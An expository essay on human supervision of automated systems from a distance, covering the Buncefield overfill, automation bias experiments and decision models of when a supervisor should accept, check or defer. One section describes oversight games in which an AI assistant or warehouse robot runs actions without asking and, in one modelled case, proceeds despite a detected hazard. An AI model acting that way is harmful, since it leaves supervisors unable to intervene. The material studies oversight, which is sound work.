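# Human oversight of automated decision support when supervisors lack the operator's local context

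## What the remote supervisor sees and what the operator knows

In human oversight of automated decision support, software interprets measurements or recommends an action, and a person has the authority to accept, question or reject the result. In many fields, that person works away from the site. Hospital staff monitor intensive-care patients from another building, onshore engineers monitor data from drilling rigs, and office workers answer queries from driverless taxis.

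The operator is the person on site who runs or attends the process, patient, vehicle or case. The automated system takes measurements and infers a computed reading from them, which can be a value, alarm, score or classification. The remote supervisor monitors, approves or overrides from a distance, relying mainly on transmitted data. An override is a human decision that departs from the system's recommendation. Local context is any information that exists on site but is missing from the data the supervisor sees.

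Engineers call this kind of work supervisory control, an idea that came out of space flight. Signals to a distant spacecraft can take minutes or hours, so people on the ground cannot steer it in real time, as Hawley, Mares and Giammanco recount in *The Human Side of Automation* (2005), a US Army study of air defence. The engineer Thomas Sheridan proposed dividing control between the ground crew and the onboard computers. Control is now divided the same way in a good deal of work where no radio delay requires it.

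### From the tank to the screen

On the night of 10 December 2005, Tank 912 at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England, was filling with petrol. The staff monitoring it were on the same site but depended on a screen, much as a remote supervisor would. According to Process Engineering's *Buncefield blast linked to faulty controls* (2006), petrol came in at 550 cubic metres an hour from about 7 pm. From about 3 am the gauge reading stopped changing, though the tank was still filling. The tank should have been full by 5.20 am. Automation World's *UK Fire Probe Could Have Broad Impact* reports that pumping continued for another 40 minutes after the overflow began, and even increased. A separate high-level switch, meant to shut off the flow automatically, was inoperable, according to the official report, the Competent Authority Strategic Management Group's *Buncefield*. The vapour from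 the spilt petrol exploded.

Between the petrol and the person at the screen there were several steps, and information dropped out at each.

Tank 912 had a servo gauge, which follows the surface of the liquid with a small weight on a wire. Its output is the position of the weight, which indicates the petrol level only while the mechanism moves freely. Someone standing beside an overfull tank can also smell vapour, hear falling liquid and feel the vibration of a pipe that is still carrying fuel, none of which a level gauge records.

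Software then converted the signal into a level and compared it with alarm limits. The alarms used the same signal as the display, so a gauge that froze below the limit could not set them off. A level also looks the same on a screen whether the gauge has worked for years or stuck recently. For the gauge at Buncefield, Elliott (2016), in *CAST Analysis of the Buncefield Incident*, counts 14 gauging faults in three months. *The Buncefield Incident* (2013) reports that service engineers left the gauge working after each visit, but it stuck again.

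The display also limited what staff could see. One screen served several tanks and showed the full status of only one at a time, according to Human Factors 101's *Buncefield 11 December 2005*. The gauge's history was in shift logs, service reports and the memories of the people who worked there. Some of them had started timing the filling of tanks with alarm clocks because they did not trust the gauge. This was a sensible local routine based on experience with one instrument, and a supervisor with only the data feed would not have known about it or the reason for it.

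Four years later, a different part of the measurement system failed in an accident in Puerto Rico. At the Caribbean Petroleum terminal, a float and tape measured the level in each tank, and an electronic card was supposed to transmit the measurement to the control room. The card on Tank 409 was out of service, according to the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), so operators had to record the level by hand every hour. They used a mechanical gauge on the tank's outer wall, and the people in the control room did not know that the tank was overflowing, the board said in Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB to investigate Puerto Rico tank farm fire, blast*. The control room could at least see that the reading was missing, whereas a frozen reading looks the same as a steady tank level.

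The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the paper on which most later work on the subject builds, that automatic systems should fail obviously. An automatic controller can hold a variable steady against a growing fault, which hides the fault until the trend is beyond control.

She also described a kind of local context that no sensor could supply. Operators keep in mind the results of predictions and decisions they have already made about the process, rather than raw data, and this knowledge takes time to build up. Operators of manually controlled plants would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to step in quickly can act only on minimal information. A supervisor who received every measurement on the site would therefore still lack this knowledge, at least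 for the first half hour.

### Three supervisory jobs

The title "remote supervisor" covers several jobs that need to be considered separately, because missing local context causes different problems in each.

The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described jobs monitoring many sites as combining very high responsibility with very little to do. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where little happens for more than about half an hour. Supervisors therefore have to rely on alarms to detect problems, which leaves open who will notice when an alarm has failed. Making people keep a log is a traditional remedy, but she observed that people can write down numbers without taking them in. Distance also makes it harder to know what is normal at each site. The operator knows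 that one pump always runs hot and another never does. A supervisor of thirty sites would need to know such facts about all thirty, and nothing on the screen prompts them to ask about the ones they lack.

Approving a proposed action is different because the supervisor receives a proposal and knows that a decision is due. Sheridan's ten-level scale of automation, which Hawley and colleagues reproduce, distinguishes a computer that acts only if a person approves from one that acts unless a person vetoes the action within a limited time. In both cases the supervisor sees the proposal and whatever grounds the software displays for it. The display probably doesn't show reasons against the proposal, such as a half-finished repair or the operator's reason for choosing another course an hour ago.

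The supervisor also cannot redo the computer's work. Bainbridge pointed out that when a computer decides faster than a person and uses more variables, the person can judge only whether a decision seems acceptable. If the designers brought in the computer because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear on what basis the human is supposed to judge. She called this an impossible task. "Impossible" may be too strong for slow decisions, where the supervisor has time to ask questions, but it fits fast ones well. Hawley and colleagues report that the Patriot air defence system, in a fully automatic mode with operators monitoring, engaged ballistic missiles successfully in both Gulf wars but also fired on friendly forces an unacceptable number of times because of misclassified tracks.

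The remaining job is to answer a question that the software sends. A driverless taxi might transmit an image and ask whether a school bus ahead has its signals on. Vigilance is hardly an issue, because the query gets the supervisor's attention. But the supervisor has none of the feel for the situation that Bainbridge's operators came in early to acquire, and a question that someone wrote in advance directs what the supervisor looks for. A yes-or-no query about signals has no obvious place for a remark about something else in the road. The software also sends no question when it is confident and wrong, so answering questions cannot correct those errors.

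### Bias and missing information

Good supervision requires situation awareness. Hawley and colleagues, following the engineer Mica Endsley, divide this into perceiving what is present, comprehending what it means and projecting what will happen next. Losing context can prevent any of the three. On Tank 912, situation awareness would have meant seeing the flat reading, recognising that the gauge was stuck and anticipating an overflow at about 5.20 am.

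Automation bias means giving an automated output more weight than the available evidence warrants. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two usual forms. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong output despite available evidence against it.

In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues use "automation bias" for the effect of wrong advice and "complacency" when advice is missing. Parasuraman and Riley call all overreliance "misuse". A broader sense of "automation bias" that covers both wrong and missing advice is more convenient here, because a remote supervisor is exposed to both.

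The important word in the definition is "available". At 4 am, a supervisor who can see only the level in Tank 912 sees a steady number and no alarm, just as they would if the tank were at rest. If the supervisor does not know that petrol is still flowing in, or that the gauge tends to stick, believing the reading is rational but wrong. If the screen also showed the flow rate of 550 cubic metres an hour, the supervisor could work out that nearly 1,300 cubic metres would enter the tank between 3 am and 5.20 am, so the level could not stay the same. A supervisor who had taken in both figures and still trusted the gauge would be showing automation bias.

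Telling the cases apart requires asking what a careful person would have concluded from the information the supervisor had. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies a similar standard to attention. It works out the best way to divide one's looks among the tasks in a flight simulation and assigns a penalty to departures from it. Without such a benchmark, any failure to look at the right dial at the right moment is mistaken for complacency, even one that the best possible schedule of looks would also have produced.

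Automation bias can also occur when people have plenty of information. In the British Post Office scandal, a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, who ran local branches. Kahn and colleagues treat it as a notable case of automation bias because those who relied on the system accepted its errors despite substantial contrary evidence, and preferred to believe that hundreds of postmasters had committed theft and fraud. A lack of information alone cannot explain this, but automation bias may not be the only other cause. A researcher they quote blames a gross failure of management, and an organisation that has begun to prosecute people has its own reasons to defend its records.

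In real incidents, missing context and excessive trust in the system are hard to separate. When context is missing, so is the evidence that would have exposed a bias, and investigators, who have all the records, can easily mistake a supervisor's lack of information for excessive trust. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If a supervisor's screen lacks a flow rate, training in scepticism won't supply it, but adding it only helps if the supervisor looks at it.

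Independent verification, which means checking a reading against a source that does not share its likely causes of error, helps with both problems. A second screen fed by the same gauge is not independent, and neither were the level alarms on Tank 912. The tank's high-level switch was a separate device and so nominally independent, but it did not work. At Caribbean Petroleum, checking the level at the tank wall bypassed the dead transmitter card but still relied on the same float, so whether a check is independent depends on which fault one suspects. CSB investigators concluded that multiple layers of protection, such as an independent high-level alarm or automatic overfill prevention, would most likely have averted the release.

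### What distance can add

A remote supervisor may sometimes judge a situation better than an operator who is tired or busy. Staff at Buncefield commonly worked 84 hours in seven days with no fixed breaks, according to a bulletin from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), and they filled road tankers while monitoring three incoming pipelines. A rested supervisor elsewhere, with only one thing to think about, might have made better use of half the evidence. Bainbridge concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure.

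Distance also allows one specialist to serve many sites, although Bainbridge warned that a supervisor who does not practise loses the skill to take over. Someone at a distance can also compare records from separate visits. Each engineer who visited Tank 912 left the gauge working and had some reason to think the problem was fixed. *The Buncefield Incident* relates that investigators, working well away from the tank, found the pattern of faults by putting together the shift logs, the service reports and the gauge's own records. The staff had been coping with the gauge by using alarm clocks. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that few of the usual safety measures would work without this kind of adaptability. That seems right, but the same adaptability can make a broken instrument tolerable for months, and an outsider who has never got used to the fault may be the first to object to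 it.

The authority to stop an operation can also lie with people at another site. Staff at Buncefield had no control over the flow in two of the three pipelines. Apart from the high-level switch and a manual call point on an adjacent site, their only way to stop it was to telephone another terminal. Suppose someone at that terminal sees a steady level on the screen, but a caller says that something is wrong with the tank. That person can accept the reading, have somebody check the level without using the gauge, or defer to the caller and shut the line. A needless shutdown costs money, a check takes time during which the tank may overflow, and accepting a wrong reading can lead to the loss of the depot. The questions to settle are when each choice is right and how much the supervisor must know about the site to tell.

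## A model of when to accept, check or defer

A remote supervisor can use Bayesian decision theory to compare possible actions. For each action, the supervisor multiplies the loss from each possible outcome by that outcome's probability, given the evidence, and adds up the results. The best action is the one with the lowest total, called its expected loss. The same method gives a value for missing evidence, which helps the supervisor decide whether to call and ask for it.

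Consider a leak alarm on an oil pipeline. The supervisor sees the computed reading $R$, in this case the alarm. The operator sees $R$ and also has a local cue $C$, such as a smell of oil. Before hearing from the site, the supervisor has only the probability of a leak given the alarm, $P(L \mid R)$. Bayes' rule gives the effect of the cue. It is simplest in odds, meaning the probability of a leak divided by the probability of no leak:

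$$\frac{P(L \mid R, C)}{P(\text{no } L \mid R, C)} = \frac{P(L \mid R)}{P(\text{no } L \mid R)} \times \frac{P(C \mid L, R)}{P(C \mid \text{no } L, R)}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the cue appears when the alarm is real than when it is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. Because $R$ appears in both halves of the fraction, the supervisor needs to know how often people smell oil during false alarms, which may differ from how often they smell it on an ordinary day.

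A cue is worth paying for only if it could change what the supervisor does. Its value of information is

$$V = \min_a E[\text{cost}(a) \mid R] - E_C\Big[\min_a E[\text{cost}(a) \mid R, C]\Big]$$

$V$ is the expected loss from the best action without the cue, minus the expected loss from the best action after each answer the operator might give, averaged over those answers. If the same action is best whatever the operator replies, $V$ is zero. Asking is worthwhile when $V$ is greater than the loss from asking.

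### A leak alarm with invented numbers

Every number in this example is invented. Suppose that 1% of leak alarms are real. This share is plausible, since the pipeline safety expert Richard Kuprewicz puts false alarms at 99 in 100 in Inside Climate News' *Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice*, an article about a 2010 oil spill in Michigan. The operator notices an odour in 60% of real leaks and in 0.3% of false alarms. The loss is 400 units for continuing to pump through a leak, zero for continuing through a false alarm, 5 for stopping in either case, and 0.5 for asking the site.

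In 100,000 alarms, the operator's observations would divide up like this:

| | Real leak | False alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odour noticed | 600 | 297 | 897 |
| No odour noticed | 400 | 98,703 | 99,103 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Of the 897 alarms with an odour, 600 are real, or about 67%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer, because multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 99 by the likelihood ratio of 60 / 0.3 = 200 gives odds of 200 to 99. Without an odour, the probability that an alarm is real falls to 400 / 99,103, or about 0.4%.

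Stopping has a lower expected loss than continuing when the probability of a leak is above 5/400, or 1.25%. At 1%, the expected loss is 0.01 × 400 = 4 for continuing and 5 for stopping, so a supervisor with only the alarm to go on should keep pumping.

Now suppose the supervisor asks. After a report of an odour, continuing would cost about 0.67 × 400 = 268, so the supervisor stops and pays 5. With no odour, continuing costs about 0.004 × 400 = 1.6, so the oil keeps flowing. The expected cost per alarm has three parts:

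- the call itself: 0.5
- stopping after an odour: 0.00897 × 5 ≈ 0.045
- continuing through the leaks that nobody smelled: 0.004 × 400 = 1.6

The total expected loss with the check is about 2.145, a little over half the 4 expected from continuing unchecked. Excluding the 0.5 for the call, the expected loss is 1.645, so the check has a gross value of about 2.36. Most of the remaining loss comes from leaks the operator missed, because a leak is less likely when the operator smells nothing but is still possible.

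The best choice depends on the starting probability. With the other numbers unchanged, asking has the lowest expected loss when between about 0.22% and 2.75% of alarms are real. Below that range, a leak is too unlikely to justify the call. Above it, the supervisor should accept the alarm and stop without asking. If waiting for an answer adds to the damage from a real leak, the extra damage counts in only 1% of cases, so it would have to exceed about 185 units to cancel the benefit of asking.

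The remaining option is to defer to the operator, who in this example sees everything the supervisor sees and can also smell the odour. The operator could therefore decide alone and save the 0.5. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this for a person and an AI assistant who share the same goals. If one party's observations add nothing to the other's, the better-informed party can make the decision, even if neither sees the whole situation. If one party can pass on everything it has observed, the other can decide just as well. An odour is easy to describe over the phone, but the argument for letting the operator decide is stronger when the observation is harder to describe, such as a pump that sounds wrong to someone who has worked beside it for ten years.

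In practice the supervisor often has information that the operator lacks, such as the pressure at the next station. Garber and colleagues use a small game to show what happens when each side holds a piece. An assistant has code for deleting files, which works with either the old or the new version of an operating system. The assistant can tell which version the code suits, and only the person knows which version the computer runs. The four combinations are equally likely:

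- old code on the old system: +3
- new code on the new system: +5
- old code on the new system, where it fails harmlessly: −1
- new code on the old system, where it crashes the computer: −5

If the assistant always asks, the person's best reply is to approve on the new system and refuse on the old one, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. Running old code loses at most one point. A supervisor and an operator could divide decisions in a similar way, with each acting alone where a mistake would do little harm.

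Garber and colleagues also found cases in which the assistant should defer to the person less often when the person is given more information. Giving supervisors better data is therefore not necessarily a reason to send them more decisions.

### Checks that share a cause of error

Suppose that instead of calling the site, the supervisor consults a second analyst in the same office who reads the same telemetry. If the supervisor has already used all the information in the data, the analyst is as likely to give any particular opinion when the alarm is real as when it is false. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the probability stays at 1%. If the consultation costs 0.5, the expected cost rises from 4 to 4.5.

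Garber and colleagues call observations like the analyst's redundant, meaning that once we know what the supervisor saw, what the analyst saw is statistically independent of whether there is a leak. A second analyst can still catch a mistake in reading the screen, which may be reason enough to have one, but agreement between two people who saw the same data is no stronger evidence of a leak than one person's judgment.

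Many checks are only partly redundant, which makes them easier to overrate. Suppose a second pressure sensor responds to 90% of real leaks and, on its own, to 5% of false alarms (these numbers are also invented). Its likelihood ratio is 18, so a positive response raises the probability of a leak from 1% to about 15%. But if vapour pockets in the pipe cause three quarters of the false alarms and always affect both sensors, the second sensor responds to about 76% of false alarms and its likelihood ratio drops to about 1.2. A positive response then raises the probability to just under 1.2%, below the 1.25% at which stopping is worthwhile. The supervisor would keep pumping whatever the second sensor showed, so it has no value for this decision even though it detects 90% of leaks.

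The operator's sense of smell can have the same weakness. A maintenance crew draining a section of pipe may lower the pressure and also release a smell of oil, in which case the smell is not an independent check on the alarm.

### When the supervisor dismisses the answer

So far the supervisor has acted on whatever the operator reports. Suppose instead that they dismiss a reported odour with probability $b$ and keep pumping, because the software rates the alarm as probably false. That would be a commission error, since they would be following the software despite having heard evidence against it. A dismissed report prevents no damage, so the gross value of the check falls from 2.36 to 2.36 × (1 − $b$). The call still costs 0.5, so checking is no longer worthwhile once $b$ exceeds 1 − 0.5 / 2.36, or about 0.79.

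By that threshold, a supervisor who ignores three reports out of four should still call, because acting on the fourth saves so much. A policy of always asking the site can therefore look worthwhile while losing most of its possible benefit. At $b$ = 0.5, the expected cost is about 3.3, which is closer to the 4 for never calling than to the 2.145 for calling and listening.

People can also err by listening too much. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, cites a finding by Balakrishnan and colleagues that people rely on an algorithm too heavily when their own insight is worth more, and too lightly when it is worth less. It also cites a finding by Snyder and colleagues that people rely on algorithms when they have to decide quickly. If that holds for control rooms, $b$ will be highest in emergencies.

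### The broken leg

The classic argument for local knowledge comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, who in 1954 compared expert judgement with simple statistical formulas. A formula might predict very well whether a man will go to the cinema this week, but someone who knows he has just broken his leg will predict better. In the terms used above, the broken leg is a cue with a very large likelihood ratio, and it is missing from the formula because it is so rare.

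*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) argues that if people have information that an algorithm's data leave out, there is reason to think that no algorithm can replace them, however sophisticated. Comparing average accuracy does not show whether human judgement improves the best algorithm available, which is the useful question. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) describes an expert who sees both $X$ and $U$ while the algorithm sees only $X$. The expert can be less accurate than the algorithm overall and still add information from $U$.

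In the leak example, suppose the operator smells oil in 1% of false alarms instead of 0.3%, and treats every smell as a leak. The operator is then wrong about 1.4% of the time, counting missed leaks. A rule that treats every alarm as false is more accurate, since it is wrong only 1% of the time, but it never finds a leak. The operator's report still lowers the expected cost from 4 to about 2.2.

Meehl did not think that the broken leg justified overriding formulas freely. *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), which he wrote with Robyn Dawes and David Faust, argues that people see too many exceptions. When experts may depart from a formula as they please, they make more wrong corrections than right ones. Most of the special circumstances that people notice are less obvious than a broken leg, and their effects are less certain than its effect on a trip to the cinema.

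How much damage this does depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. If both cost the same, the supervisor should override only when the operator's report makes a leak more likely than not. When 1% of alarms are real, the supervisor should therefore not follow an operator who smells oil in more than about 0.6% of false alarms. If a missed leak costs 400 and a needless shutdown costs 5, the operator could smell oil in as many as 38% of false alarms and the call would still be worth making. Dawes, Faust and Meehl's objection is therefore strong for predictions about cinema trips but rather weak for an operator who wants to stop a pipeline.

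Supervisors should defer more to local knowledge when it points to a danger than when it excuses one, at least where little is lost by stopping. Suppose the probability of a leak is 5%, so the supervisor ought to stop, but the operator wants to keep going and says that this alarm always goes off in cold weather. The explanation justifies continuing only if it brings the probability below 1.25%. Even if the operator explains away every false alarm like this, they must do the same for no more than about 24% of real leaks. An operator who can explain away almost any alarm will not meet that standard.

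Records can show whether people find real exceptions. For instance, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that staff screening calls about child maltreatment were less likely to follow a risk score when the displayed score was wrong.

*The Value of Context* (Iakovlev and Liang, 2024) analyzes the same question mathematically. It compares an algorithm that uses the same large set of facts about everyone with a human evaluator who learns fewer facts but can choose different ones for each person. The "value of context" is the most a person can gain when the evaluator learns the facts that best suit that person's case.

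The value of context can be large. In one example, a fact that the evaluator always sees is favorable if it matches a second fact and equally unfavorable if it does not. The evaluation is 0 when the evaluator does not see the second fact and jumps to its maximum when they do. If the second fact has no bearing on the outcome, the value of context is zero.

Their main result is that the expected value of context shrinks towards zero as the number of possible facts grows, if nobody knows in advance which of the extra facts matter or how. When there are many facts, learning any selection of them still leaves the outcome dependent on many unknown combinations, and the average over those combinations hardly changes. If the human sees 10% of the extra facts and the algorithm sees 90%, under mild conditions 14 facts are enough to make the algorithm the better choice for someone who wants an accurate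 evaluation.

This result only partly weakens the case for consulting the operator. Iakovlev and Liang leave out the possibility that the human has information the algorithm cannot get, which is the operator's only advantage here. Their result can also fail when people know beforehand what some of the extra facts mean, and everyone who works on a pipeline knows what a smell of oil means. The result does undermine calling the operator with an open-ended question. Someone could estimate a likelihood ratio for the answer to "Can you smell oil at the valve?", whereas "Is anything unusual?" invites the operator to search a long list of oddities for one that seems to fit.

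An organisation can also decide in advance which facts to give the algorithm and which to leave to staff. *Better Together?* (2025) describes a field experiment in which a child protection agency deliberately gave its algorithm only case histories and left current concerns to its workers. The study suggests that this division may have helped the workers and the algorithm complement each other.

### When the system has the private information

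Software can also have evidence that its supervisor lacks. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) models a person and an algorithm that each receive a private signal. A judge, for example, may learn something from a defendant in the courtroom that is not in the algorithm's data. But the algorithm's evidence helps only if the person can tell from its message that something is wrong.

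Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, analyses that problem with a hypothetical warehouse robot. The robot proposes to fetch an item from a high shelf at speed. Its cameras and force sensors have detected a partly collapsed shelf bracket. The robot's supervisor works on the warehouse floor but cannot read the sensors, so she is in the same position as a remote supervisor. The robot has no data on how she weighs safety against speed.

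If the bracket is failing, there is a 70% chance that the stack topples, at a cost of 1,000, and a 20% chance that the robot drops the item, at a cost of 700. The remaining outcome costs nothing, so the expected payoff is −840. If the shelf is sound, the expected payoff is +430. Before the robot sends any message, the supervisor puts the probability of a hazard, $q$, at 0.30. For her, the retrieval is worth

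$$0.70 \times 430 - 0.30 \times 840 = +49$$

so she would let it go ahead. She would intervene only if $q$ were above 430 / 1,270, or about 0.34.

The robot can either act or ask, and asking reduces the joint payoff by 100. Whether it asks depends on how the supervisor interprets a request. If she treats it as routine and learns nothing from it, she still puts the hazard at 0.30 and approves. Software designed to maximise the joint payoff will not make a request that lowers the payoff without changing her decision, so the robot acts without asking and the stack probably comes down. Tong calls the range of cases like this a "slab" of avoidable harm. In these cases, the system has detected the danger and a shutdown would help, but the supervisor's prior belief keeps her from stepping in.

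Now suppose both sides understand that the robot asks only when it has detected a hazard. A request then raises $q$ from 0.30 to 1, and the supervisor stops the retrieval. Whatever her prior, asking is worthwhile if the probability that she minds a toppled stack more than a slow retrieval is above 100 / 840, about 12%. In the example this probability is 50%, and the expected gain over never asking is 0.30 × (0.50 × 840 − 100) = 96.

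The robot's request is informative only because it is rare. If the robot asked before every retrieval, the supervisor's estimate would stay at 0.30 each time, and the supervisor would be in roughly the same position as someone who receives a hundred leak alarms for every leak.

Tong also considers repeated rounds. A supervisor who ignores requests can learn from outcomes, which in the warehouse means accidents. With a failing bracket, each retrieval has a 90% chance of ending in a toppled stack or a dropped item. Neither ever happens with a sound shelf, so one accident shows that the bracket is failing. Alternatively, the robot can ask even though the supervisor will approve the first retrieval anyway, and she takes the request into account from the next round on. Tong shows that this is better than never asking if the probability that the supervisor cares is above a threshold, which is somewhat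 higher than 12% because the benefit of asking comes later than the drawback.

An operator with a phone is in much the same position as the robot. Calling the control room takes time and may irritate people, so an operator who expects to be ignored has a reason to stop calling. The supervisor may then take the silence to mean that nothing is wrong. The earlier calculation for $b$ assumes that the operator keeps reporting odours however often the supervisor dismisses the reports, so it probably underestimates the harm of dismissing them.

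### What the models assume

The leak calculation needs rates that hardly anyone has. If the operator noticed an odour in fewer than about 13% of leaks, perhaps because the pipe is buried or the nearest person is a mile away, asking would no longer be worthwhile. A site with one alarm a week and one real leak in a hundred alarms would need about 19 years to record ten leaks, and even ten would be too few to reliably distinguish 13% from 30%. The model is more useful for finding out which numbers would change the decision than for making it.

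The model also assumes that a wrong decision has the same consequences for everyone. Garber and colleagues and Tong make the same assumption by giving both parties a shared payoff. In a real company, the operator may take the blame for a needless shutdown while the supervisor answers for missed deliveries. An operator with a reason to keep quiet will report fewer odours than they smell, and a formula that assumes honest reports will not correct for that.

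Garber and colleagues assume a perfectly rational person, a single decision and no penalty for requesting human feedback. Tong adds a penalty for asking and allows for a supervisor who ignores what a request implies, but the one-shot thresholds cover only approving or stopping, not a partial fix. Tong leaves open the best policy over many rounds and the case in which the physical situation carries over from one round to the next. The second gap matters for pipelines and tanks, where a leak ignored in one round is larger by the next.

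None of these models can show how often real supervisors dismiss a report, or whether they would make the call at all. $b$ has to be measured, and it may vary with workload, training and the system's past accuracy.

The hardest assumption to satisfy is that the supervisor knows which cue to ask about. A supervisor can estimate the value of asking about an odour because everyone knows that leaks smell. At Buncefield, a supervisor who had never heard of the alarm clocks would have undervalued calling the site, because they could not have included the clocks in the calculation.

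## Experiments on automation bias and checking

Laboratory experiments can measure something close to $b$ in the leak example, the probability that a supervisor dismisses good evidence because the software disagrees with it. The experimenter decides when the automation will be wrong and gives participants access to correct evidence, so a lack of information cannot explain why some follow the wrong advice. Most of the participants are students, and in most of these experiments the evidence comes from instruments, whereas the supervisor in the leak example hears it from a colleague on the phone.

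### Missed events and wrong instructions

The usual starting point is *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), which compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without an automated monitoring aid. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details of what appears to be the same experiment.

Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events on the screen and recommended a response.

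The aid was right on 88 of the 100 events, failed to announce six, and gave a wrong instruction on the other six. The researchers told participants that the aid was imperfect but the gauges and the map were always accurate.

Participants with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for those without it. (The report's discussion gives the aided group's accuracy on these events as 65%, but its averages imply 59%.) Participants with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%). Only one person followed none of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

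In the NASA report, participants averaged 88.67 correct responses over all 100 events with the automated aid and 83.68 without it. The unaided group did better only on the events where the aid failed. Skitka and colleagues write in their abstract that participants without automation outperformed those who had it, and Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) argued that the gap should cause alarm about cockpit design. Readers who see only these statements could easily conclude that people are better off without such an aid.

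With the aid, participants gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events it got right and about six fewer on the other 12. The benefit would disappear if an error on one of those 12 did a little under twice as much damage as an error on one of the 88. In a real cockpit, the events that automation misses may well be the dangerous ones. The experiment can't show whether they are, because a gauge in the red zone meant the same thing whether or not the aid had announced it.

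Participants underestimated how reliable the aid was. On average they thought it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. They relied on it anyway, so a supervisor who expresses doubts about a system may still not be checking it. Participants who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

Loft (2023), in *Automated decision aids*, found that people who used an aid to spot aircraft on conflicting paths were more accurate than unaided people when the aid was right, and made more errors than them when it was wrong.

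### Looking at the evidence without noticing it

The flight experiment could not show whether someone who followed a wrong instruction had looked at the gauge first. AutoCAMS, a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system, was better suited to testing this. It hides each tank level, flow rate and history graph until the participant clicks on it, then shows it for ten seconds and logs the click.

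The system runs by itself until a fault occurs, such as a leaking valve or a failed sensor. An alarm then turns red, and the participant must identify the cause, order the right repair and control the affected part by hand during the one-minute repair. Meanwhile, they must also record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appears about twice a minute. An automated aid can supply a diagnosis. Each fault has its own symptoms, so for most faults two to four readings are enough to confirm or refute the aid's diagnosis.

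Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 56 engineering students on this task and tested their knowledge of the faults. Fourteen then worked without an aid, and the other 42 used one of three versions of the aid. One version gave only a diagnosis, another also listed the necessary actions, and the most automated version carried out the actions once the participant confirmed them. The researchers warned everyone with an aid to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

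The aid gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one, which 18 of the 42 participants (43%) followed. Of the 14 people without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly, so it was not hard to identify.

Of the 18 who followed the wrong diagnosis, seven had skipped part of the necessary check. The other 11 ordered the wrong repair even though they had opened every reading they needed to tell that the aid was wrong.

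Manzey and colleagues doubt that the participants who followed the wrong diagnosis saw the contradiction and decided to trust the aid anyway. Participants who caught the error slowed down when the readings did not fit the diagnosis, but those who followed it spent about as long on each reading as they had when the aid was right. The researchers compare this to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something they are looking straight at.

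Timing is indirect evidence, because a person might see a contradiction and dismiss it quickly. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey therefore ran another experiment, with 88 students, in *Misuse of automation*. They stopped the simulation as soon as a participant had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, then asked which readings the participant had opened and how those readings related to one another.

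Eleven people had followed the wrong diagnosis. Six of them had not finished checking it. The other five had opened all the information, but four of them seemed to have had little or no awareness of what it showed, so at most one person noticed the contradiction and followed the diagnosis anyway. Five people are weak evidence for a theory of attention, though their answers agree with the timing data from the earlier experiment.

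If this is right, a log showing that a supervisor opened the correct page is weak evidence that they checked anything. Asking them to copy down the number may not help much either, given Bainbridge's point that people can write down numbers without taking them in. A question about how two readings fit together, such as whether a level is rising as fast as the inflow implies, would be harder to answer without thinking. The researchers asked questions like this afterwards to measure awareness, so we can only guess whether asking them beforehand would improve it.

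Skitka also found little sign that people consciously prefer a computer to other evidence. She gave 70 students a written story in which an aircraft's computer reports a fire in one engine while the gauges show that the other engine is failing. Each student chose between the computer and the gauges 18 times, with the reliability of both stated each time. They mostly followed whichever source was more reliable. On a scale from −1 (always the gauges) to +1 (always the computer), the average was 0.01. Among 69 other students given a similar story about a car, the average was −0.01.

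Some students leaned towards the computer and others towards the gauges, which the averages do not show. The stories also made the decision much easier than it would be at work. The students had nothing else to do, had both pieces of evidence in front of them, and were given a reliability figure for the gauges, which real gauges lack. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a general human preference for whatever a computer recommends.

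### The effort of checking

People check less when checking takes more work. In the first of these AutoCAMS experiments, participants completed 97.6% of the necessary steps when two readings were enough to verify a diagnosis, and 93.1% when they needed three or four. They completed 91.1% for the hardest faults, which also required them to intervene in the system and watch what happened. For these faults, most participants using the most highly automated aid opened the readings but tended to leave out the interventions.

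These declines are small, but the extra effort was also small, only a few more clicks. Checking takes much more effort for a remote supervisor who has to telephone a site, find the right person and wait for them to walk to a valve. The experiments do not show how much checking declines when it takes that much effort, though it would be surprising if it declined less.

Some of the checks that participants dropped had little value. Over time, they opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential, while still opening more than 90% of the essential ones. Manzey and colleagues consider this sensible because it saved effort without harming the diagnoses.

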